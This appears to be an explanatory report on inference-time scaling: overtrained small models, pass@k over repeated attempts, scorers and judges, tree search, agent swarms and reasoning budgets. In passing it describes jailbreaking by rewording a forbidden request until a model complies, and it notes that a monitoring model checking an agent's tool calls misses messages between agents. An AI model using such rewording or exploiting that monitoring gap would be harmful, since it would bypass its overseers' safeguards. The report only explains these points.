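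Their loss measures how likely the model is to succeed at least once. For each question it is the negative logarithm of the probability that at least one of the k attempts is correct, averaged over all questions. They predict it by adding one term to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

G and g are fitted constants, and the new term shrinks as the number of attempts grows. With a single attempt, the term is constant and the formula reduces to the original.

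With both budgets fixed, the model's size N determines the amount of training text, D, and the number of attempts, k. D is the training budget divided by 6N, and k is the inference budget divided by 2N. A larger model lowers the term A/N^a, but it gets less training text, which raises B/D^b, and fewer attempts, which raises G/k^g. Of these two penalties, the original formula includes only the one for less text. Adding the penalty for fewer attempts makes the best model smaller, so the same training budget allows more text.

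Roberts and colleagues also built a version that predicts accuracy directly. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average probability that one attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts, overestimates accuracy because questions differ in difficulty. If a model always solves half the questions in a test and never solves the rest, p is 0.5 and the formula gives 99.9 per cent accuracy with ten attempts, although the model will still solve only half.

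To avoid this error, they describe how the probability of success varies between questions with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. Two numbers, u and v, set its average and its spread, and fitted formulas calculate both from the pretraining loss that N and D predict. Average accuracy with k attempts is then

1 − Beta(u, v + k) / Beta(u, v)

where Beta is a standard mathematical function. When u and v are both 1, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally common. The average is again 0.5, but ten attempts now give 91 per cent accuracy.

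In both the loss version and the accuracy version, the best model is far smaller than the one that minimises pretraining loss, and it is overtrained even more heavily in the accuracy version.

### The test on small models

Roberts and colleagues fitted the loss and accuracy versions only to 85 models that other researchers had trained at ordinary ratios. They then used both versions to predict the results of 21 heavily overtrained models, which they had trained in the same way as the 85. The 106 models have 5 million to 901 million parameters. The loss version had a relative error of 2.8 per cent and the accuracy version 8.4 per cent, and both tended to predict better results than the models achieved.

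They also compared the models directly on eight tasks, four from existing tests and four made up of simple questions that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the study. Every model had a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs and an inference budget of 2 × 10^9, which allows 27 attempts by a 37-million-parameter model but only one by a 901-million-parameter model. The best overtrained model scored higher than the best conventionally trained one on all eight tasks. The table shows accuracy on six of them, with model sizes in brackets. The models in rows marked "fine-tuned" were trained further on the correct answers to example questions from the same test.

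| Task | Best overtrained model | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| SciQ, fine-tuned | 66.8% (84M) | 57.6% (347M) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |
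| ARC-Easy, fine-tuned | 8.2% (37M) | 3.4% (455M) |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 1.4% (37M) | 0.3% (901M) |
| OpenBookQA, fine-tuned | 2.6% (37M) | 0.38% (901M) |

In some of these wins, both models almost always fail. Before fine-tuning, both scored below 2 per cent on all three science tests. On SciQ, the only science test where fine-tuning produced useful accuracy, the overtrained model scored more than five times as high as the other model before fine-tuning, but only about a sixth higher afterwards. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters was also somewhat lower after fine-tuning, though still far above 20.

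The measure favours many attempts because it counts a question as solved if any attempt would have been right. Roberts and colleagues calculated the chance of this from the probability that each model gave to the correct answer, without generating any answers. The measure assumes a perfect check that uses no compute. One of the questions asks for the capital of Egypt, and 27 guesses help there only if something else can recognise the correct city, and then the model is not needed. The results are more relevant to tasks such as programming, where checking an answer is often easier than producing it, but the tests included no such tasks.

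Roberts acknowledged several of these limits in a talk, transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026). He said his team chose simple tasks with one correct answer because the chance of success is hard to estimate when a problem has many valid solutions. An audience member pointed out that heavier training can make a model's answers more alike, so extra attempts add less. Roberts replied that the team had given every model the same fine-tuning and had not modelled how much compute to use for that stage.

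The formulas from Sardana and colleagues account for the volume of use but not for repeated attempts. Those from Roberts and colleagues include repeated attempts but take both budgets as given, so a developer deciding whether 27 attempts per question are worth paying for still has to estimate how many questions people will ask.

### What overtraining does to later stages

Pretraining loss is an imperfect guide to a finished model's performance, because developers change the model afterwards. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares snapshots of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, taken at different points in pretraining and then each trained to follow instructions. Before instruction training, more pretraining always helped. Afterwards, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3 per cent worse on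 an instruction-following test and about 2 per cent worse on a science test than the version with 2.3 trillion.

To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of each. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. Fine-tuning also alters the parameters, and it did more damage to the longer-trained models. Past some point, this growing sensitivity outweighs the gains from training on more text.

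They saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the smaller model's decline began at around 2,500, so the larger model may not have been trained for long enough to show one.

Overtrained models also lose more quality when compressed. Providers often quantise a model, storing each parameter with fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. According to *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), the resulting increase in loss grows with the amount of training text and shrinks with the number of parameters. With enough text per parameter, or few enough bits, further pretraining makes the quantised model worse. Sardana and colleagues' dollar estimates assume that storing each parameter in eight bits does not affect quality. If this assumption is wrong for heavily overtrained models, the savings are smaller than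 the table shows.

### Whether the result carries over to frontier models

A few developers have used far more training tokens per parameter than the experiments did. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* describes a model with 350 million parameters trained on 28 trillion tokens, about 80,000 per parameter. Roberts said in his talk that the model is close to the forecast of the Train-to-Test laws. Pretraining it took about 5.9 × 10^22 FLOPs. The same compute could train a 22-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, but each attempt by the larger model would take 63 times as much compute as one by the smaller model.

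Liquid AI's results show the drawbacks of this strategy. Training on 28 trillion tokens instead of the previous version's 10 trillion, and adding large-scale reinforcement learning, raised the model's score on one instruction-following test from 18 to 41 per cent, but its score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro only from 19 to 20. An 800-million-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 37 on MMLU-Pro. Liquid AI recommends its model for extracting data and calling software tools, and advises against using it for creative writing or for maths and code, where automatic checks make repeated attempts most useful.

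For the largest models, the supply of text is the main obstacle. Companies do not publish the sizes of these models, but *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the biggest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active for each token, and use 1.3 × 10^27 FLOPs of pretraining. By the 6ND rule, that implies about 170 trillion training tokens. At Liquid AI's ratio, a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters would need about 100 quadrillion tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

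A shortage of text pushes developers toward larger models. The essay estimates that from 2027 the lack of text will make frontier models larger than they would be with unlimited text. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, studies the extreme case of a fixed body of text and unlimited compute. With existing methods, repeating the text more often and adding parameters did not help, because the models began to memorise the text. After the researchers raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times the usual strength, larger models had steadily lower loss.

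The ratio of 20 is also a poor baseline for mixture-of-experts models like these. By the essay's estimate, when one parameter in eight is active, the ratio that minimises loss for a given training budget is about three times that of an ordinary model. The 130 tokens per active parameter implied by its figures for 2026 would therefore be close to that optimum and would not indicate overtraining.

Leading models have both shrunk and grown over time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Anthropic's best model, Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated that the largest frontier models had around 400 billion parameters, fewer than the original GPT-4. The essay's figure for 2026 is 25 times that. Both figures are guesses from indirect evidence such as prices, speeds and hardware. They fit the view that heavy use favours smaller models only while developers can get enough training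 text and do not need capabilities that only larger models have.

### Model shape and response time

The 2N rule gives the same inference compute for two models of the same size, but one can take several times longer to answer. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman found that latency, the time a user waits for a complete reply, differed by up to 3.5 times. One model with about a billion parameters was slower than another with 14 billion.

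The main cause is depth, because a chip can do much of the arithmetic within a layer in parallel but has to run the layers one after another. *The Framework Tax* (2023) measured the effect on variants of BERT, an earlier language model. Every extra layer added a fixed delay, because the main processor has to send the graphics chip a new instruction for each operation. Making the layers wider added no delay when the chip handled few requests at once, since it had spare arithmetic capacity. With larger batches that capacity ran out, and wider models slowed down faster than narrow ones.

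Bian, Yan and Venkataraman added a model's shape to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues by multiplying its formula by 1 + eR^c, where R is the model's width divided by its number of layers and e and c are fitted constants. They also replaced the forecast of lifetime use with limits that a developer knows in advance: the largest model that fits on the device, the amount of training text available and the longest acceptable wait. After fitting the law to small models, they used it to choose designs with about a billion parameters and trained three of them on the same 30 billion tokens.

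| Layers | Width | Average accuracy | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,048 | 0.52 | 3.61 seconds |
| 16 | 2,560 | 0.52 | 2.57 seconds |
| 12 | 3,072 | 0.52 | 1.96 seconds |

Halving the number of layers and widening them made the model 1.8 times faster without reducing its accuracy. The measurements come from a single chip answering one request at a time, where extra width slows a model least. A provider that serves hundreds of users at once should expect a smaller speedup.

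Removing layers can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which these accuracy figures do not cover. Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, therefore kept the number of layers fixed and varied the width and the division of parameters between attention and the rest of each layer. Across more than 200 trained models, the loss was lowest at an intermediate width, and widening the model further raised it.

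They then used the resulting law to choose designs, and trained these and the design of Meta's Llama 3.2 on the same 100 billion tokens. Their fastest designs, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, generated up to 42 per cent more tokens per second than Llama's and scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on average. A different 1-billion-parameter design, chosen for the lowest loss, scored 2.1 points higher. They tested no fine-tuned models and none larger than 3 billion parameters, and have not fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models.

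## Many attempts at one problem

The Train-to-Test laws favour small, heavily trained models because a developer can run them many times on each question with little compute. The benefit of repeated attempts depends on how much the model's chance of success varies between problems, and on whether there is a way to tell correct attempts from wrong ones.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and no attempt influences another. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

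pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Roberts and colleagues could not put a test's average p into this formula, because questions differ in difficulty. The error can be large even when success is rare. If p is 2 per cent on every question, 100 attempts at each solve about 87 per cent of them. If p is 4 per cent on half the questions and zero on the rest, the average is still 2 per cent, but 100 attempts at each solve only 49 per cent of the questions, and 10,000 attempts solve 50 per cent.

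A single-attempt score therefore can't predict the results of repeated attempts, so researchers have to measure them by running the model many times on each problem. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and three are correct. The standard method estimates the success rate for ten attempts by calculating how often ten drawn at random from the 100 would include at least one correct attempt, which is 27.3 per cent of the time. Putting p = 0.03 into the formula instead gives 26.3 per cent. Estimates made this way are too low on average because the formula's curve flattens as p rises. Neither method helps with a problem that the model never solved, since p could be zero or one in a million.

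### Ten thousand attempts

The best-known measurements are from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They report coverage, their term for the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, which is pass@k averaged over a test. Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four tests: GSM8K and MATH (maths word problems), MiniF2F (maths problems to prove in the formal language Lean) and CodeContests (competitive programming problems). On a fifth test, SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct tried to fix real bugs in software projects. Each attempt there was a long session with search and editing tools, so the researchers stopped at 250 per problem. They also ran smaller models on MATH and CodeContests.

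| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43 per cent of the problems. DeepSeek solved 56 per cent, but the tests that graded its attempts were also used to select the successful ones, and a programmer fixing a new bug often has no such tests yet. The Pythia result on MATH needs more caution, because only the final answer had to match and a model with 160 million parameters probably reached many of those answers by luck.

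### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often fits the formula exp(a × k^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative constants. Once coverage is high, the unsolved share of a test falls as a power of k. If b is −0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves the unsolved share. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points to the same pattern in work by Hughes and colleagues on jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps rewording a forbidden request until the model complies.

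The power law arises because problems vary in difficulty. On any one problem with success rate p, the chance of failing all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially and so much faster than a power law. After k attempts, a model has solved nearly all the problems on which p is well above 1/k and almost none on which it is well below. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 mostly adds problems with a success rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and the next tenfold increase adds the band below that. If each band contains about the same number of problems, every tenfold increase in attempts adds the same number of percentage points. Coverage then rises in a straight line when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic axis, as it roughly did for Llama 3 and Gemma over several orders of magnitude.

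If the share of problems with a success rate below some small x is proportional to x^u, the unsolved share follows a power law, falling in proportion to k^−u, where k is the number of attempts. The Beta distribution that Roberts and colleagues used has this property. With its parameters u and v both equal to 1, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), so a tenth of the problems remain unsolved after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99.

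The law fails on a test that contains a group of impossible problems, and a curve fitted to the first hundred attempts does not reveal this failure. The fit was also visibly poor in some ordinary cases, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F.

Models from one family had coverage curves of about the same shape, shifted left or right on the logarithmic axis. We would expect this if a larger model multiplies every small p by about the same factor. When p is small, the chance of solving a problem depends only on p × k, so making each attempt ten times as likely to succeed has the same effect as making ten times as many attempts.

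### When many cheap attempts beat a better model

Llama 3 70B takes about nine times as much compute per token as the 8B version, so it is the better use of compute only if it raises the chance of success per attempt more than about ninefold. For the same FLOPs, the 8B model always reached higher coverage on MiniF2F, GSM8K and MATH, while the 70B model almost always did better on CodeContests.

Brown and colleagues found the same kind of result using 2024 prices. On SWE-bench Lite, they compared five attempts by the DeepSeek model with one attempt by each of two stronger models, all using the same software tools.

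| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Solving more issues with further attempts costs much more per issue. Five attempts at each of the test's 300 issues solved about 89 of them, at 12 cents per solved issue. At the same price per attempt, 250 attempts at each issue would cost $540 and solve 168, so the additional 79 would cost about $6.70 each.

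Snell and colleagues, who found that a model 14 times as large did better than their small model on the hardest questions, also studied how to use a fixed inference budget. They ran a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH and sorted the questions by how often the model got them right. A search guided by a learned scorer beat plain repeated sampling on fairly hard questions. On easy ones it got worse as the budget grew, because it increasingly found wrong answers that the scorer rated highly. Choosing the method and budget to suit each question's difficulty matched the accuracy of plain sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute needed to estimate the difficulty.

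### Recognising the correct answer

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of the MATH problems was 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts per problem and 98.4 per cent with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues had to pick one answer without knowing the solution, their best improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

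Majority voting and learned scorers are two ways to choose an answer from many attempts. A majority vote returns the answer that the model gives most often. If 60 per cent of attempts give the right answer and the other 40 per cent agree on one wrong answer, a vote among 101 attempts is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the proportions are reversed, it is right about 2 per cent of the time, and more attempts make it worse. Voting reduces the effect of chance errors, but it can't find a right answer that the model reaches only once in a thousand attempts. It also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers.

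A learned scorer is a model trained to rate answers, or a general language model asked to judge them. It can in principle pick out a rare correct answer, but only if it is wrong much less often than the model is right. Suppose a scorer accepts every correct answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. However many attempts it makes, its chance of being right can't exceed

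p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If the scorer accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers (f = 0.01), the ceiling on accuracy is 92 per cent for a problem the model solves one time in ten, 50 per cent for one it solves one time in a hundred, and 9 per cent for one it solves one time in a thousand. Raising the ceiling to 90 per cent on the last problem would require a scorer that accepts only about one wrong answer in 9,000. Extra attempts extend coverage to problems the model rarely solves, so they widen the gap between coverage and actual accuracy.

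Real scorers have a further weakness. A system usually takes the highest-scoring answer rather than a random acceptable one, so more attempts mean more chances for a wrong answer to get the top score. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan analyse this mathematically in a simple model. A trained predictor makes k guesses at a number, and a judge with its own estimate of that number gives higher scores to the guesses closest to that estimate.

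If the judge's estimate of the answer is nearly right, every extra guess reduces the error. With a perfect judge, the average squared error falls as 1/k², because k guesses spread over a range are about 1/k of the range apart, so the nearest is about that far from the truth. The error falls more slowly if few guesses land near the truth, which is one reason extra sampling loses its advantage over extra training on harder tasks.

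If the judge is badly wrong, the error falls at first and then rises as the number of guesses grows, because having more guesses lets the judge pick one closer to its own wrong target. Picking the top-scoring guess only some of the time limits the damage. Halder and Pehlevan also found, in experiments with two small language models on school maths problems, that results improved up to a certain number of guesses and then got worse.

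An exact checker avoids most of these problems. Lean's proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so if the theorem is stated correctly, f is effectively zero and coverage equals accuracy. Unit tests, which run code and compare its output with the expected result, are less strict because a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that more attempts let more wrong programs through. They also list known biases of language models used as judges, such as favouring longer answers or answers in a particular position.

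Checking answers also takes compute, so a budget for many attempts has to cover both generating and checking them. Some selection rules compare every candidate with every other, which for 1,000 candidates means about a million comparisons unless the developer uses an approximation. The most efficient number of attempts differs from question to question.

### Searching among unfinished answers

A system that checks only finished answers wastes compute finishing attempts that went wrong early. Hariri and colleagues distinguish three ways to use extra inference compute on a fixed model, although many systems combine them.

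| Method | Use of extra compute | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single path | Continues or revises one answer | An early mistake stays unless the model notices it |
| Many complete attempts | Generates whole answers, then selects one | The selection rule picks a wrong answer |
| Tree search | Scores unfinished answers and continues the promising ones | The scorer drops a good start or keeps a bad one |

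Tree search can solve a problem with much less compute than repeated complete attempts. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24 per cent, so the model needs about 410 attempts, or 2,060 steps, on average. If a perfect scorer checks every step, the model can repeat each one until it is right, which takes about 17 steps on average.

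The saving depends on the scorer even more than before, because its errors compound from step to step. If the scorer lets through 10 per cent of the wrong steps, an accepted step is correct 81 per cent of the time, and all five steps in a chain are correct only 35 per cent of the time. Half a solution is also harder to judge than a whole one, and unit tests can't run on half a program. Systems often search first and then use a vote or a checker on the finished answers.

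A search with a fixed token budget can also run out of tokens when it has several unfinished answers and no complete one. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) describes a search that takes the remaining share of the budget into account when choosing which branch to extend and whether to open new ones. It explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing answers as the tokens run down.

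### Teams of agents

An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or code editor and reading the results. The agents in a team, often called a swarm, can all attempt the same task. Epoch AI gives Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro as examples. Claude Research instead gives each agent a different part of the question. Coding agents often change the same files, so they can undo or block each other's work.

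Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling*, quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), treats teams of agents as another form of inference scaling. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each agent therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team, working in parallel, could in theory finish in about half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving a single agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. Economists who study research call this effect "stepping on toes" and describe it with an exponent, λ, where n agents perform as well as one agent with n^λ times as many tokens. A λ of 1 would mean no loss, and Ord's range implies a λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

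To match a single agent, a team of n then needs n^(1−λ) times as many tokens and finishes n^λ times as fast.

| Agents | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | Extra tokens at λ = 0.5 | Speed-up at λ = 0.7 | Extra tokens at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2× | 2× | 2.6× | 1.5× |
| 10 | 3.2× | 3.2× | 5× | 2× |
| 100 | 10× | 10× | 25× | 4× |
| 10,000 | 100× | 100× | 630× | 16× |

The last rows extrapolate a pattern from small teams to much larger ones. At 10,000 agents, the two ends of Ord's range differ sixfold in both time and tokens, so the choice of estimate matters a lot.

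Naam (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that more agents mostly increase speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, though he admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. Some of the disagreement is about units, because a team can have a respectable λ and still improve scores disappointingly little. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of tokens, so a team of ten agents that is worth 3 to 5 times as many tokens gets only 50 to 70 per cent of the points that a real tenfold increase would bring. On FrontierMath, where McFadyen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase adds about 12 points, the team would add six to eight.

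The most striking success came in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI used a swarm that Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts at about 10,000 agents. The result proves that a large team of agents can solve a problem of that difficulty, but it doesn't show how much the number of agents added beyond what the underlying model could have done with the same tokens and more time.

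Some tasks cost less with a team of agents. An agent usually rereads its whole history at each step, so if every step adds the same amount of text, doubling the number of steps quadruples the reading. Dividing the steps among m workers who don't read each other's notes cuts the total reading by a factor of m. Doubleword, which sells access to models, reports that auditing a large set of files cost about $6.70 with a swarm and would have cost about $1,800 with one agent. The second figure is projected from a run that covered about 7 per cent of the files and used 27.7 million tokens, 95 per cent of them on rereading. An agent that summarised its history would have cost much less. An audit is also close to the ideal case for a team, because each file can go to one worker.

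Teams can also mix models. Cursor, which makes programming software, uses its strongest models to divide up a goal and faster, cheaper ones to do most of the pieces. Supervision adds to the compute used. According to Kilo, another maker of programming tools, OpenAI checks the tool calls of its Astra model with a second model that uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the agent it monitors, and this doesn't cover messages between agents.

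### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Most research and engineering tasks have steps that depend on other steps. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates such tasks as networks, in which agents can start a step only after the steps it depends on are complete. It bases their shape on two real searches, one for a way to train a language model and the other an image generator. A typical network has 723 steps in 17 layers, and steps take from 1 unit of time in the top layer to 10 in the bottom layer.

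At those settings, one agent needs about 3,000 units of time to complete everything. The longest chain, with one step in each layer, takes 93.5 units, and adding agents cannot shorten it. Even a perfectly coordinated team could therefore finish at most about 33 times as fast as one agent.

The goal is often to find the best result rather than to finish every step, as in a search for a training method. Chai's simulation also gives each step a value. The best result in a typical network is worth about 0.83 on his scale, and about one in six networks contains a result worth 0.95 or more. By the same pass@k formula, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one of six independent searches was working in such a network. A team that cooperates inside one poor network can't do better than that network's best result.

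Pal, Wang and Buehler tested a similar distinction with language-model agents in a simulated world, comparing agents that could see and build on each other's inventions with agents that worked alone. Downes (2026) reports in *SwarmWorld* that interaction helped most when success depended on building and maintaining a body of technology, and less when the aim was to find a single record-setting object.

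Better coordination could raise λ. Mollick (2026) had expected that people would have to design how agent teams are organised, much as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, he concluded that he was wrong because models had learned to organise the work themselves. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct other agents. According to Moonshot's figures, cited by Doubleword, a team it directed finished 4.5 times faster than a single agent and scored 17.8 points higher on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

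### Copies that make the same mistakes

Agents running the same model have the same weights, and so the same success rate on each problem. If that rate is zero for one copy, it is zero for all of them. In the earlier example, where p is 4 per cent on half the problems and zero on the rest, the correlation between the results of any two attempts at the same problem is only about 2 per cent, but it reduces the share of problems solved by 100 attempts from 87 per cent to 49 per cent.

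Copies of a model that talk to each other can do worse than copies that work alone. A copy that reads another's mistaken conclusion may build on it, and a vote among the copies can then count the same mistake several times. The copies are also poor judges of each other's work, because an argument that misled one is likely to mislead another.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that groups of agents who approach a problem differently should make deeper discoveries than any single system. They rely on formal results and on studies of human organisations and science, and do not measure the effect in language models. Simple arithmetic supports the basic idea. Suppose each of two models has a 4 per cent chance per attempt of solving half of the problems and no chance on the rest, and that which half one model can solve is independent of which half the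 other can. Fifty attempts by each would solve about 68 per cent of the problems, against 49 per cent for a hundred attempts by either one. If both models fail on the same problems, the mixture gains nothing, and models trained on much the same text probably share many of their failures.

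## Longer reasoning on one problem

Independent attempts at a problem all start from the same prompt, so each one has to solve the whole problem on its own. A longer chain of reasoning can make more progress because each step builds on the text before it.

Longer reasoning helps because a transformer runs through its layers only once for each token, so it can chain together only a limited number of steps before it outputs that token. Suppose a puzzle consists of 1,000 notes, each giving the location of the next, and a network with 80 layers can follow one note per layer. A single pass gets to the 80th note. If the network writes down the location it has reached, the next pass can continue from there, and 13 passes reach the end. A thousand separate copies that wrote nothing down would all stop at the 80th note. Real models take smaller steps and write out far more of them, but the written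 text likewise gives a model with fixed weights a memory and lets it do more computation in sequence.

### Effort settings and token budgets

Users usually control how much a model reasons before it replies through an effort setting, a named level that does not fix the number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has six levels, from "none" to "max". A developer can also cap the reasoning tokens in each call, or set a total token budget for the whole task, which counts everything the model reads and writes.

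McFadyen and colleagues used all of these controls together. They ran Anthropic's models at the "xhigh" level and OpenAI's at "high", capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call, and allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on their five main tests. Agents use that many because they reread their history at each call. A model can read only a limited length of text at once, called its context window, so when the history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary of it.

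The token cap per call and the total token budget affect scores differently. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, reportedly peaks at about 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. But scores on the exam kept rising as the total budget grew well beyond the usual 64,000 tokens, partly because the models could submit an answer and then try again. In half of the runs on the main tests, the software also reported whether each submission was correct and allowed up to 999 submissions. The curves from those runs therefore reflect gains from many checked attempts as well as from longer reasoning.

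McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed total budget among several shorter attempts. Splitting helped most on the medical and exam questions. It helped least on tasks in a persistent environment, such as a software project, presumably because each new attempt has to redo the groundwork.

### Accuracy against the logarithm of tokens

Over a wide range, each doubling of the number of tokens adds roughly the same amount to accuracy. Ord found this for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 on the hardest MATH problems. The success rate in hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rose in the same way as the token budget increased.

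*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 open models on five maths and science tests, without setting how long each model reasoned, and estimated the FLOPs used per question. On the easier maths tests, GSM8K and MATH500, accuracy levelled off below 10^16 FLOPs, about ten seconds of an H100's peak output. On competition maths and GPQA it levelled off much later. Most points on these curves are different models, so the curves mix the effect of model size with the effect of longer reasoning, and the levelling off shows the limit of the group rather than of any one model.

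Prucs and colleagues also reported that models became more efficient between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but they measured efficiency as average accuracy divided by the logarithm of FLOPs, which gives compute very little weight. A model that scores 60 per cent with 10^15 FLOPs per question rates the same as one that scores 64 per cent with 10^16, so four points of accuracy offset a tenfold increase in compute. The upward trend therefore mainly reflects higher accuracy.

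As with repeated attempts, the straight line on a logarithmic scale comes partly from the mixture of tasks in a test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the time a skilled person takes on each of 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it. The tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that take a person 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes, and an agent needs tokens in proportion to that time. Every tenfold increase in tokens then brings another quarter of the test within reach, and a person given ten times as long would gain as much. The straight line is therefore weak evidence that reasoning itself has diminishing returns, because it would appear even if the work an agent did grew in proportion to the tokens it used.

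The gains at large token budgets come from the longest tasks. Models needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8 per cent of AISI's shorter hacking tasks. No model completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

This makes a single score hard to define. Evaluators often report the score at which the curve levels off, but METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, points out that no such score exists if the curve never levels off. Evaluators can instead choose a target score and report the least spending needed to reach it, but this measure is undefined for a model that never reaches the target.

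### ARC-AGI from 2024 to 2026

ARC-AGI results have included costs as well as scores since the first reasoning models. In ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, previewed in December 2024, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute, a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase. The extra compute went mainly on more attempts per puzzle, 1,024 instead of 6, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning.

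Scores fell back to single figures on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and spending more did not reliably raise them. The table combines results that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, published in June 2025 with two later ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition that the third system won under strict limits on compute. The last row comes from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

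| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| o3-pro (high) | 4.9% | $7.55 |
| Best competition entry, 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Poetiq's system using GPT-5.2 (X-High), December 2025 | 75% | under $8 |

The rows use different sets of puzzles, and Poetiq, a startup, used the public set, which is the easiest to prepare for, but the differences are too large to come from the choice of puzzles. In June 2025, o3-pro cost nine times as much as o3 and scored lower. Six months later, after changes to both the model and the software around it, the same money bought a score about 15 times as high.

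By mid-2026 the best models gained little from more reasoning. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting from high to max increased the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 88.3 to 90.4 per cent, while its score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed at 97.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, released in November, at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the same as several competitors, and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

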